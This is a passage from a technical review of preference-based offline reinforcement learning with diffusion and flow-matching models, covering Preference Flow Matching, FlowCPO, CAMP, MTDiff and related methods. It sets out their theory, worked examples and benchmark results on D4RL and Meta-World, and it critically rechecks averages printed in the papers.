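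SynthER's results also vary between studies. Qing, Chi and colleagues (2026) found in *BiTrajDiff* that SynthER raised TD3+BC's average from 75.1 to 78.6 over nine locomotion datasets. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, they measured 76.4 with SynthER, but it scored only 54.0 in the comparison with FTB. If the higher figure is right, most of FTB's lead on that dataset disappears.

Qing and colleagues generate a future and a past separately from the same recorded state and join them, which can connect behaviours that never occur together in the data. They found that training on unfiltered trajectories was highly unstable. Removing trajectories with unusual states made training more stable, and keeping only those with high predicted reward improved the policy further. FTB filters by score alone, so an impossible trajectory can pass if the score model rates it highly. This is a greater risk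 when training a value function, which relies on the generated next state, than when training a policy that only copies the actions.

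## Can improvement be learned without any preference score?

Preference Flow Matching (PFM), the 2024 method of *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching*, learns to improve behaviour without the score model that FTB needs. It trains a network directly on labelled pairs to turn each rejected sample into the preferred one. However, this teaches the network to reproduce typical winners of the comparisons rather than find the best behaviour.

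### Moving rejected actions towards preferred ones

Flow matching trains a vector field, which gives a direction and speed at every point. Sampling starts at a point drawn from a source distribution and follows the field from time $u=0$ to $u=1$. In PFM's control version, each point is a short sequence of actions $a$, and the network $v_\theta$ also receives the state $s$ in which the sequence begins.

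For training, take a labelled pair with rejected actions $a^-$ and preferred actions $a^+$, and pick a random time $u$. Place a point $a_u$ on the straight line between them, add a little noise $z$, and train the network to predict the direction from one end to the other:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\|v_\theta(a_u,u,s)-(a^+-a^-)\|^2\big],\qquad a_u=(1-u)\,a^-+u\,a^++\sigma z .$$

If the rejected action is 0.2 and the preferred one is 0.8, the target velocity is 0.6 at every point on the line between them, and moving at that velocity for one unit of time leads from 0.2 to 0.8. Where lines from different pairs cross, the network learns their average velocity, so a sample may not end at the preferred action it was paired with. But with ideal training and starting points drawn from the rejected samples, the outputs as a whole are guaranteed to have the same distribution as the preferred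 samples.

A diffusion model has to start from Gaussian noise, whereas flow matching can start from any distribution that can be sampled. PFM depends on that flexibility, although most flow-based reinforcement learning still starts from noise. Flow matching is also faster. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) reports that it can produce an accurate sample in as few as one to five network evaluations, because the learned paths are nearly straight, compared with 5 to 100 evaluations per action for diffusion-based control.

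PFM leaves the original policy, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, unchanged. At run time, this policy proposes an action sequence, and the flow then modifies it. PFM would therefore work even for a policy that the user can query but not retrain.

### The winning distribution

Suppose the reference policy generates two action sequences from the same state and a person picks the better one. Let $w(a)$ be the average win rate of $a$, meaning the chance that it beats a random sample from the reference policy. The winner then has the distribution

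$$p^+(a)=2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,w(a).$$

The factor of 2 appears because either sample could win. Since no win rate exceeds 1, one round of selection can at most double an option's probability.

Theorem 4.1 of *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* characterises this distribution as the solution of an optimisation problem:

$$p^+=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log w(a)\big]-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

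The first term favours options that win often. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises policies for departing from the reference. The proof combines the two terms into $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p^+)$ plus a constant, and this is largest when $\pi=p^+$.

The usual reward-based objective has a similar form, but it averages the log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, and multiplies the penalty by an adjustable strength $\beta$. Log-odds have no upper limit. They are 4.6 for a win probability of 0.99, 9.2 for 0.9999 and infinite for 1, so if one option always beats another, the reward term overwhelms the penalty at any $\beta$. A small dataset can have the same effect when the true preference is uncertain, because an option that happened to win all three of its comparisons has an estimated win probability of 1. In PFM's objective, a certain win contributes $\log 1=0$, so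 the first term can't grow without limit.

This protection does not require flow matching. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes Identity Preference Optimization, which uses the win probability instead of the log-odds and so also stays bounded. Imitating the preferred samples has the same target distribution as PFM. The theorem assumes that the network learns the distribution exactly, so it doesn't rule out errors in states that the labels never covered.

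### A worked example with three options

In a simple example, a reference policy chooses equally often among three options, A, B and C, with Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, ln 2 and ln 4. Their exponentiated rewards are 1, 2 and 4, so C beats A with probability 4/5 and B with probability 4/6. C wins half the time against another copy of itself, so its average win rate against the reference policy is (0.80 + 0.67 + 0.50)/3 ≈ 0.66.

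| Option | Average win rate | Reference | One pass | Two passes | Reward-based, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| B (reward ln 2) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| C (reward ln 4) | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

After one pass, the policy still chooses the best option less than half the time. Even if C won every comparison and B always beat A, one pass would raise the probability of choosing C only to 0.56.

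*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) derives the exact gain from imitating winners. The new policy beats the reference policy with probability 0.5 plus twice the variance of the options' average win rates. In this example, this is 0.53, compared with 0.66 for always choosing C. If the reference policy generates only options of similar quality, the variance is small and imitation gains almost nothing.

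A second pass needs new labels, because people must compare samples from the improved policy. In the example, raising C's probability above 0.9 takes seven passes. With a reward model fitted to the first set of labels, lowering $\beta$ could achieve this without more labels, since $\beta=0.1$ already gives C a probability above 0.99. However, the result depends on the reward model's accuracy, and a low $\beta$ would concentrate probability just as strongly on an option that the model overrated.

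Zhang and Ranganath found that the better target did not guarantee a better result. In their language-model experiments, imitating winners performed about as well as their formula predicted, while reward-based optimisation fell well short of its theoretical potential. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of optimisation.

### Where repeated passes lead

Theorem 4.2 of *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* states that repeated passes converge to a uniform distribution over the options with the highest average win rate against the original reference policy. Both parts of this claim are too strong.

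Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse the same kind of repeated selection under the Bradley-Terry model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They prove that it converges to the reference policy restricted to the highest-reward options, provided that the reference gives those options some probability. This limit need not be uniform. If two equally good options start with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, every pass multiplies both by the same factor, so the second stays three times as likely.

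If preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the limit can even be a different option from the one the theorem predicts. Suppose B beats A and C 60% of the time each, and C always beats A. With a uniform reference policy, C has the highest average win rate, 63% against 57% for B, so the theorem predicts C. But repeated selection eliminates A, after which C mostly faces B and loses 60% of the time, so the process ends at B. This matters because independence from the Bradley-Terry model is one of PFM's main claimed advantages.

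### Tests on points, images and text

The two-dimensional toy experiment used a true reward with eight Gaussian peaks and a reference policy that covered only part of the plane. The true reward determined which of two sampled points was preferred. A reward model trained on these labels assigned high values to regions without data, and a policy optimised against it moved into those regions, even with a KL penalty of $\beta=1$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also failed to find the preferred regions. PFM reproduced the distribution of the preferred points, and further rounds with new labels moved its samples closer to the peaks.

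The experiment shows a real way for reward learning to fail, but it is an easy test for PFM because it includes no offline algorithm like IQL, which relies only on actions in the data.

In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier's confidence in the requested digit determined which image was preferred. PFM obtained higher preference scores than reward-based fine-tuning and DPO, and came close to perfect alignment after two rounds.

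For text, the task was to write positive film reviews. PFM converted each review into a list of 1,024 numbers, used the flow to change those numbers and decoded the result into text. A sentiment classifier gave reviews from the reference model an average score of −0.36. Applying the flow once raised this to 0.64, and applying it five times raised it to 2.75, compared with 2.02 for reward-based fine-tuning. The flow had 1.5 million trainable parameters and the language model 124 million.

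Those five applications used the same flow with no new labels, so neither theorem covers them. The flow seems to have learned a general direction towards positive sentiment that remained useful beyond its training data. It is unclear whether repetition would also work for a robot's actions, since pushing a joint further in a helpful direction eventually overshoots. The control experiments did not apply the flow repeatedly.

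### Results on control tasks

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* tests control on 12 D4RL datasets: random, medium and expert data for Ant (a four-legged robot), Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. For each dataset, the reference policy is a behavioural clone of the data. It generates 1,000 pairs of length-10 segments, with both segments in a pair starting from the same state, and a scripted teacher labels each pair.

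Unlike offline PbRL, this set-up requires a simulator, because the pairs are new rollouts of the cloned policy. It also uses far more labels than the 15 per task that FTB used, although FTB's labels compare longer stretches of behaviour.

The experiment has three baselines: the cloned policy, the same policy fine-tuned with DPO, and a policy trained from scratch to imitate only the preferred segments. The table gives mean normalised scores over five random seeds.

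| Data | Cloned policy | DPO | PFM | Imitating winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Medium | 61.1 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 61.1 |
| Expert | 109.2 | 111.8 | 110.6 | 38.1 |
| Average | 60.0 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 36.0 |

PFM improved on the cloned policy by 3.1 points on average. A third of that gain came from one dataset, Walker2D medium, where the score rose from 60.4 to 72.6 with standard deviations of 18 and 16. PFM beat DPO by only 0.6 points on average, and DPO did better on expert data. The paper illustrates reward overfitting with an Ant episode in which the DPO policy overrated an action and failed, but the averages suggest that such failures lowered DPO's scores only slightly.

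Imitating the preferred segments worked far less well than PFM, although both methods are meant to produce the same distribution. The gap was largest on expert data, where the cloned policy that generated those segments was already excellent. Imitation probably did worse because 1,000 short segments are too few to train a policy from scratch, whereas PFM keeps the cloned policy and learns only a correction. Fine-tuning the cloned policy on the preferred segments would have been a fairer comparison.

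The experiment provides evidence that a flow can modestly improve a cloned policy without retraining it. It can't establish whether doing without a preference score improves control, because it had no baseline policy trained on a reward model fitted to the 1,000 labels.

### Starting from unlabelled samples

PFM trains its flow on rejected samples but applies it to every proposal from the reference policy, because nobody labels the proposals at run time. About half of them would have won a comparison. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* argues that, if preferences are uncertain, any proposal could also have been a loser, so the training data covers the region around it. This ensures that the flow has learned a direction there, but it doesn't ensure that the outputs follow the distribution of winning samples.

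A flow that maps losing samples to winning ones can overshoot when it is applied to unlabelled samples. Suppose the reference policy draws one number from a standard Gaussian, and people always prefer the larger of two draws. The losers average −0.56 and the winners 0.56. An exact flow from losers to winners moves a typical number up by about 1.1. Unlabelled samples average 0, and the flow moves them to an average of about 1.2, roughly twice the winners' average. This overshoot helps if larger is always better, but does harm if the best action is just above the typical one.

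The paper measures the effect on Walker2D by generating two segments at each decision, using the true reward to find the worse one, and starting the flow from it.

| Walker2D data | Start from any sample | Start from the worse of two | Choose the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 72.6 | 80.6 | 76.3 |
| Expert | 108.4 | 109.2 | 109.1 |
| Average | 60.9 | 63.9 | 62.4 |

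Starting from the worse sample gained 3 points on average, almost all of it on the medium data. This version needs the true reward at run time, so it is useful only as a diagnostic. In theory it should do no better than choosing the better of two samples, since both produce exactly the winning distribution. The 4-point difference between them on medium data is well within the variation between runs, as choosing the better sample had a standard deviation of 8. Choosing between samples with a learned score would be a low-compute alternative to PFM, but the paper does not test it.

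Using a source close to the target may also cause problems. In image generation, *Is There a Better Source Distribution than Gaussian?* (2025) found that sources closely resembling the target could worsen results because they left out rare kinds of image. A source made of rejected actions should leave out less, since those actions come from the same policy as the preferred ones.

### Later flow-based methods

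Most later flow-based preference methods return to starting from Gaussian noise and train the generator itself. They use rejected samples as examples to avoid rather than as starting points.

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCPO*, train on both sides of each pair. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be a slowly updated copy of the network's vector field $v_\theta$. FlowCPO forms two fields on opposite sides of it:

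$$\mu=v_{\text{old}}+\beta\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}),\qquad \nu=v_{\text{old}}-\beta\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}).$$

$\beta$ sets the distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$. Training fits $\mu$ to the preferred samples and $\nu$ to the rejected ones. Because $\nu$ is a mirror image of the network's field $v_\theta$, fitting it to rejected samples pushes $v_\theta$ away from them. The loss adds two squared errors, so it can't fall below zero. A simplified flow version of DPO instead subtracts the error on rejected samples, so its loss can fall without limit as that error grows.

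Han and colleagues tested FlowCPO only on images. With pairs generated by the model they were fine-tuning, it scored 0.87 on rendering text correctly, compared with 0.74 for the flow version of DPO and 0.70 for imitating preferred images alone. With pairs from other image generators, imitation did better on several measures. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) also deals with images, and *What Matters in Preference Post-Training of Continuous Autoregressive Speech Language Models* (2026) deals with speech, so neither addresses control tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies with Density Transport* (Lei, Daniilidis and Loquercio, 2026) moves a policy's actions towards better ones on control tasks, but it uses rewards instead of preferences.

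Two methods have been tested on real robots. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator stop a failing robot, return it to an earlier state and demonstrate a correction. The failure and the correction form a preference pair. Across four two-armed tasks and two base policies, FlowPRO succeeded 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 80% to 88% for a standard method that adds the corrections to its imitation data. In a packing task, learning from both the failures and the corrections succeeded 94% of the time after one round, compared with 90% for imitation alone. When objects began in unfamiliar places, the rates were 91% and 75%. Because the preferred actions come from a person, they can be better than anything the robot's policy would generate, whereas PFM's preferred actions are limited to what its reference policy generates.

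*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original policy frozen, as PFM does, but uses a preference score. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to pairs that each contain a human correction and the robot's own proposal, then adds the gradient of the model's score to the policy's vector field at each generation step. In 200 attempts at inserting plugs and connectors, the guided policy succeeded 90.5% of the time and the frozen policy alone 69%. Fine-tuning the policy to imitate the human corrections, without a score, reached 84.5%.

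## How can one diffusion model represent preferences across several tasks?

FTB and PFM train a separate model for each task, since the standards for judging how a robot opens a door don't apply when it presses a button. *Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAMP (Conditional Alignment via Multi-task Preference representations), which trains a single diffusion planner for many tasks. CAMP uses preference labels to arrange trajectories from all the tasks in one space. For each task, it finds the point that represents the best performance and conditions the planner on it.

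### Demonstrations and returns as conditions

A planner for several tasks needs inputs that specify which task to do and how well to do it. *Diffusion Model is an Effective Planner and Data Synthesizer* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduces MTDiff, a planner that gets both without using preferences. It identifies the task from a prompt made up of a few short pieces of an expert demonstration. It also receives the robot's recent states and a requested return, and generates a sequence of actions directly. Classifier-free guidance strengthens only the effect of the return.

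He et al. tested MTDiff on all 50 Meta-World tasks with randomly placed goals. For data, they trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on each task and saved its experience. The "near-optimal" dataset holds all of this experience, from the first random movements to expert behaviour, while the "sub-optimal" dataset holds only the first half and so contains far less expert behaviour. With near-optimal data, MTDiff succeeded 59.5% of the time, slightly less than behavioural cloning with a task number as an extra input (MT-BC, 60.4%) but more than a multi-task version of IQL (MT-IQL, 56.2%). With sub-optimal data, MTDiff had the highest success rate at 48.7%, compared with 43.3% for MT-IQL and 34.5% for MT-BC.

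Replacing the demonstration with a task number improved MTDiff very slightly, to 61.3% and 48.9%. The demonstration prompt is still useful because it can describe a new task, which a new task number can't. *CDCP* (2026) also conditions a diffusion model on prompts, for multi-task problems with safety constraints.

A second version of MTDiff generates states, actions and rewards as extra training data. He and colleagues trained it on 45 tasks, then gave it one demonstration of a task it had not seen. Adding the generated data raised TD3+BC's success rate from 23% to 66% at closing a box, from 31% to 71% at inserting an object by hand and from 42% to 56% at picking from a bin. S4RL, an older technique that perturbs recorded states, did better on the box (73%) and the bin (72%), but it used the whole dataset for each task.

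MTDiff needs an expert demonstration and a reward function for every task. CAMP replaces both with comparisons.

### Two kinds of preference

CAMP's labels depend on a target task. Within the target task, the trajectory with the higher return wins. Between tasks, any trajectory of the target task beats any trajectory of another task, however good the other one is. Suppose the data contains successful and failed attempts at pressing a button and at opening a door:

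| Pair | Winner if the target is the button | Winner if the target is the door |
|---|---|---|
| Button pressed, button missed | Button pressed | No label |
| Button missed, door opened | Button missed | Door opened |
| Button pressed, door stuck | Button pressed | Door stuck |

The labels in the second and third rows reverse when the target changes. A model that gives each trajectory one score can't fit both columns, because it would have to score a missed button both above and below an opened door to match the second row. If both labels are equally common, a Bradley-Terry model fits them best by giving the two trajectories equal scores and predicting each winner with probability 0.5. But a reward model that also receives the task number could fit all the labels.

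### A shared space with one target point per task

A Transformer encoder $f_\psi$ maps each segment $\tau$ to a Gaussian distribution over a 16-dimensional space, with mean $\mu_\psi(\tau)$ and variance $\Sigma_\psi(\tau)$. Using a distribution rather than a single point lets the encoder represent uncertainty about where the segment belongs.

CAMP's encoder does not receive the target task, so a segment has the same position in the representation space whatever the target is. The target only changes the reference point. For each task $i$, this point is a learned "optimal" representation $w_i^*$, a Gaussian whose mean $\mu_i^*$ and variance $\Sigma_i^*$ are free parameters rather than the encoding of a recorded trajectory. Training moves $w_i^*$ towards segments that are preferred when $i$ is the target and away from those that are not. A door-opening segment near the door's optimum and far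 from the button's can therefore be preferred when the target is the door and rejected when it is the button.

The idea comes from OPPO, which *Beyond Reward* (2023) introduced for single tasks. OPPO also maps trajectories into a space and learns an optimal point there, but it passes that point to a conventional policy.

CAMP combines two losses. Let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the means for a preferred and a rejected segment, and let $d$ be the ordinary distance between two points. The triplet loss is

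$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}}=\max\big(d(\mu^+,\mu_i^*)-d(\mu^-,\mu_i^*)+\delta,\;0\big).$$

The loss penalizes a pair unless the rejected segment is farther from the optimum than the preferred one by at least a margin $\delta$. If the preferred segment is 0.6 away, the rejected one is 1.2 away and the margin is 1, the loss is $0.6-1.2+1=0.4$. Moving the rejected segment out to 1.6, or the preferred one in to 0.2, reduces the loss to zero, and the pair then has no further effect.

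The other loss compares whole distributions by their KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(w^+)\,\|\,p(w_i^*)\big)+\frac{1}{D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(w^-)\,\|\,p(w_i^*)\big)}.$$

The first term falls as the preferred segment approaches the optimum, and the second falls as the rejected one moves away. When every variance is 1, the divergence is half the squared distance. The same pair has a loss of $0.18+1/0.72\approx1.57$, and moving the rejected segment to a distance of 1.6 lowers it to about 0.96. Separation alone never brings this loss to zero, so it keeps pushing rejected segments outward.

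Yu and colleagues added the triplet loss because the KL loss alone can let representations drift apart without limit and make training unstable. But the triplet loss is zero beyond the margin, so it can't pull a distant segment back. If it stabilises training, it probably does so by sorting segments correctly early on.

Training the encoder and the optimal representations together was also unstable and led to a trivial solution. CAMP therefore alternates between them, starting with the encoder, and holds one fixed while updating the other.

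Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, neither loss estimates how strongly one segment beats another, but this information can still emerge from many comparisons. A mediocre attempt wins some pairs and loses others, so some updates pull it towards the optimum and others push it away. It should therefore settle between the best and worst attempts.

### From a point to an action

The planner is a conditional diffusion model of states, built on Decision Diffuser's code. It uses the usual denoising loss and classifier-free guidance, conditioned on the representation $w=f_\psi(\tau)$ of each training segment. The model learns which segments correspond to which values of $w$. Preference labels help train the encoder $f_\psi$ but do not appear in the diffusion loss, so the diffusion model could in principle learn from unlabelled trajectories too.

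To do task $i$ on Meta-World, the agent gives the planner its current state and $w_i^*$. The planner generates the next 20 states in 200 denoising steps. As in Decision Diffuser, an inverse dynamics model then recovers the actions from consecutive states. The same inverse dynamics model can be used for every task because the tasks share the same robot and similar physics.

Unlike Decision Diffuser, this method doesn't require anyone to choose a target return. But the planner has to generate a sensible segment at $w_i^*$, which may not match the representation of any training segment. Yu and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the representation space for six tasks, and the generated segments clustered around the optimal representations. Such maps preserve neighbourhoods better than distances, so they can't show exactly how close the segments are to the optimal representations.

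### Strengthening the link between condition and plan

A conditional diffusion model can learn to ignore its condition. When Yu and colleagues conditioned Decision Diffuser on higher target returns for Hopper's medium-expert dataset, the true returns of its plans did not rise steadily. A user can work around this by trying several target returns and keeping the best, but a 16-dimensional space of preference representations is too large to search this way.

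CAMP therefore adds a term that rewards mutual information between the condition $w$ and the clean trajectory $\tau_0$. Mutual information, written $I(\tau_0;w)$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero when they are independent. Computing it for generated trajectories would mean running all 200 denoising steps during training and passing gradients back through them. CAMP uses the noised trajectory $\tau_k$ instead, which needs no generation:

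$$I(\tau_0;w)\;\ge\;I(\tau_k;w).$$

This follows from the data processing inequality. Adding noise can't increase the information about $w$, so raising the right-hand side raises a lower bound on the left.

The bound becomes loose as noise increases, and it is almost uninformative at the last noising step. If one coordinate of the trajectory and one coordinate of $w$ are both Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, their mutual information is 0.83 nats (units based on natural logarithms). It falls to 0.26 nats when the noised trajectory coordinate is equal parts signal and noise by variance, and to 0.004 nats when only 1% of the variance is signal.

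CAMP can't compute $I(\tau_k;w)$ directly either, so it trains a small network $q_\phi$ to predict the condition:

$$I(\tau_k;w)\;\ge\;H(w)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\phi(w\,|\,\tau_k)\big],$$

where $H(w)$ is the entropy, or spread, of the representations. The better the prediction, the higher the bound. In practice $q_\phi$ takes the diffusion model's predicted noise as its input. This detail is essential, because the noised training data doesn't depend on the diffusion model at all. Reading the condition from the predicted noise lets the gradient reach the diffusion model and push it to use the condition.

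The last step of the published derivation wrongly treats $\tau_k$ as independent of $w$. The final formula penalises the divergence between the overall distribution of representations and the output of $q_\phi$, so a predictor that ignores the trajectory could reduce the penalty to zero. The regulariser works only if training matches each noised segment with its own representation, as the bound above requires.

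### Results on ten tasks

MT-10 is a set of ten Meta-World tasks, including opening a drawer, inserting a peg and picking up an object. Yu and colleagues built near-optimal and sub-optimal datasets in the same way as He and colleagues, and a scripted teacher supplied the preferences. Yu's group also made two multi-task versions of OPPO. One adds a task number to the policy's input, and the other also uses a multi-dimensional representation like CAMP's. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

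| Method | Information about quality | Near-optimal data | Sub-optimal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-BC | None | 62.2 | 32.0 |
| MT-IQL | True rewards | 65.7 | 56.7 |
| MTDiff | True returns and expert demonstrations | 76.7 | 44.0 |
| MT-OPPO, task number | Preference labels | 14.6 | 14.4 |
| MT-OPPO, task number and larger representation | Preference labels | 15.4 | 10.6 |
| CAMP | Preference labels | 68.9 as printed, 63.9 from its rows | 56.2 |

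CAMP's printed average with near-optimal data does not match its results on the ten tasks, which average 63.9, and whether CAMP beat MT-IQL depends on which average is correct. The error may be in one of the task results instead of the printed average, since the reaching and window-opening tasks have identical entries, 32.0 with a standard deviation of 4.0. A success rate of 82% at opening the window would produce the printed average, and CAMP scored 81.6% on that task with the worse data. The window-opening entry therefore seems likely to be a copying error, but the paper alone isn't enough to confirm this.

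With sub-optimal data, CAMP and MT-IQL are level on average, although CAMP's results varied more between runs (a standard deviation of 9.6 against 2.1). CAMP did better at pressing the button (87% against 70%) and closing the window (98% against 76%), while MT-IQL did better at reaching (79% against 45%). Matching MT-IQL is a good result for CAMP, because MT-IQL was trained with the true rewards and CAMP was trained on comparisons, although the comparisons contained no human error.

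Diffusion planning has its clearest advantage in the task of picking up an object and placing it. With near-optimal data, CAMP succeeded 70% of the time and MTDiff 77%, while MT-IQL managed 3% and MT-BC 6%. With sub-optimal data, none of the four succeeded more than 2% of the time. Without this task, MT-IQL averages 72.7% on the near-optimal data and CAMP averages 63.2%, or 68.8% with the suspected error corrected.

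MTDiff's performance dropped much more than CAMP's when the data got worse, and it fell below MT-IQL's. He et al. had found that MTDiff outperformed MT-IQL on sub-optimal data from 50 tasks, so which of these two does better depends on the tasks or on how each group ran the methods.

The other preference-based methods were weak baselines. Most of MT-OPPO's average came from the drawer-closing task, which nearly every method completed almost every time. OPPO also scored well below its published single-task results when Yu and colleagues ran it, and they suspect that it is sensitive to the random seed. A multi-task reward model trained on CAMP's labels and followed by MT-IQL would have been a more informative baseline. Without it, we can't separate the benefit of CAMP's representation from the benefit of using preference labels in general.

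Each training update took about twice as long for CAMP as for MTDiff, because CAMP also trains the encoder and the optimal representations, but CAMP used about a third of the memory. Yu and colleagues tried a faster sampler that cut denoising time by a factor of 8.4, but early results showed that it made the generated trajectories worse.

### Representation size, mutual information and number of tasks

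Yu and colleagues tested representations with 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64 dimensions on MT-10. Performance dropped sharply with one dimension and also declined at 64. With one dimension, the optimal points for all ten tasks would lie on a line, with each task's poor attempts somewhere between them, so a segment that moved away from one task's optimum would often move towards another's. A 64-dimensional space is apparently harder to learn.

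Removing the mutual-information term had mixed effects:

| Task | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| MT-10 | 67.5 | 68.9 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 79.9 | 104.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 93.8 | 108.9 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 56.5 | 60.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 94.4 | 95.0 |

The gain on MT-10 is smaller than the variation between runs, and only two of the five single-task datasets show large gains. Yu and colleagues explain that the condition matters most when the data mixes different kinds of behaviour, as the medium-expert datasets do. HalfCheetah's medium-expert data is also such a mixture, yet the gain there was almost zero, and they count HalfCheetah among the simple tasks. They also set the term's weight separately for different datasets, from 0.01 to 1, so a user would have to tune it for a new dataset. The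 evidence for the term is good on two locomotion datasets but weak for multi-task control, which is the method's main purpose.

The number of training tasks mattered far more. On a group of five tasks, average success was 0% after training on three tasks, 4% after training on five and 51% after training on ten. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the additional rejected examples that other tasks provide. That can't be the whole explanation, because CAMP works reasonably well on single locomotion tasks without examples from other tasks. Training on fewer tasks may also have meant less data and smaller batches, because the MT-10 runs used 32 segments per task in each batch. Whatever the cause, these results suggest that CAMP may fail when trained on a small collection of tasks.

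### Tasks outside the training set

Yu and colleagues then tested CAMP on five tasks that its diffusion model had not been trained on. The averages below are recomputed from the individual results because the paper's printed averages for the three baselines (12.4, 19.9 and 17.8) do not match them.

| Unseen task | MT-BC | MT-IQL | MTDiff | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button behind a wall | 0.0 | 21.0 | 16.0 | 22.0 |
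| Press a button from above, with a wall | 21.0 | 33.0 | 72.0 | 66.8 |
| Press a handle | 43.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 | 76.8 |
| Press a handle from the side | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Unplug a peg | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Average | 12.8 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 35.8 |

CAMP leads MTDiff by 10 points on average, not the 18 calculated from the printed averages. The handle-pressing task accounts for 8 of those points. On the other four tasks, CAMP averages 25.5% and MTDiff 23.2%. Both do well at pressing a button from above with a wall present, which closely resembles a training task, and both almost always fail to unplug the peg.

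To learn the optimal representation for a new task, CAMP needs trajectories of that task with preference labels. It uses the same losses as before, and the diffusion model stays fixed. The trajectories need not come from an expert. Continuing to train the existing encoder took about a quarter as many samples as training on the original tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that a user could reuse the optimal representation of a very similar task, or take a point between those of two known tasks if the new task combines them.

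This makes the comparison with MT-BC and MT-IQL uneven. Both identify tasks by number, so they had no useful description of the new task, while CAMP had learned from examples of it and MTDiff had at least received a demonstration. Training MT-BC or MT-IQL briefly on the same new trajectories would have shown whether a fixed diffusion model with a new condition adapts better than an ordinary policy with a little more training. The experiment does show that the planner can sometimes produce useful behaviour at a position in the space that none of its training tasks occupied.

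### What "preference" means here

CAMP's training pairs were all labeled automatically rather than by people. Within a task, a scripted teacher compared true returns, so those labels required the reward functions that the method is meant to make unnecessary.

Preference labels between trajectories from different tasks show only which task each trajectory came from. They need no extra annotation if the dataset already lists the task, and they quickly outnumber labels within a task. With ten tasks and 100 segments per task, each target task has 4,950 possible pairs within the task and 90,000 with other tasks. A large set of "multi-task preferences" may therefore contain little information about quality. MT-BC and MT-IQL receive this task information as a single number.

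The rule that trajectories from the target task are always preferred to those from other tasks is also stricter than human judgment. Someone who wants a robot to open a door may prefer that it neatly press the wrong button than break the door. CAMP's rule suits tasks with separate goals, but it can't represent one task's behaviour as partly useful for another. The ablations vary the size of the representation, the mutual-information term and the number of tasks, but not the number of labels, so they don't show how many human judgments CAMP would need.

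### Preferences as weights on several objectives

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a preference is a set of weights on known rewards. A user might put 70% of the weight on a robot's speed and 30% on saving energy, and the agent should maximise the weighted sum. This requires a reward function for every objective and no comparisons, so it solves a different problem from CAMP, although both use the term "preference". Both also face the technical difficulty of giving a diffusion planner a condition that the data can support.

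*MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) conditions a planner on each objective's weight and return. Requesting the maximum return for every objective at once works badly, because the fastest run is not the most energy-efficient one. MODULI therefore scales each trajectory's returns by the best and worst returns among trajectories with similar weights, so that requesting the maximum means requesting the best returns those weights allow. On Walker2D's expert data, this raised the hypervolume, a measure of the range and quality of the trade-offs achieved, from 2.70 million to 5.20 million.

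For weights missing from the data, MODULI trains an additional network, the slider, to learn how the predicted noise changes as a weight changes. Suppose the data covers speed weights up to 0.6 and the user asks for 0.8. If the prediction for some coordinate changes by 0.4 per unit of weight, the slider adds $0.2\times0.4=0.08$ to the prediction at 0.6. Yuan and colleagues removed some weightings from 12 expert datasets and measured how far the returns in the missing regions were from the predicted best. MODULI had the smallest gap on ten of the datasets. The other two were Hopper datasets without the extreme weightings, where the planner had to extrapolate rather than interpolate.

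Other recent work applies similar conditions to designs or generated media instead of trajectories. *Pareto-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Offline Multi-Objective Optimization* (Shrestha, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) conditions directly on the desired trade-off, so it needs no separate model to predict each objective. *Preference-Guided Diffusion for Multi-Objective Offline Optimization* (2025) is closer to CAMP because it learns from pairs. It guides generation with a classifier that predicts Pareto dominance. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The comparisons come from recorded values, as they do with CAMP's scripted teacher.

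*ParetoSlider* (2026) uses explicit weights and continues to train on new samples. It argues that an earlier method, which represents preferences by learned embeddings, can reach only mixtures of the embeddings from training. CAMP's learned representations have a similar limitation. A user can ask CAMP for the best known way to open a drawer, but not for a slower and gentler way unless someone has labelled trajectories with that aim.

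## How can one planner serve people who want different behaviour?

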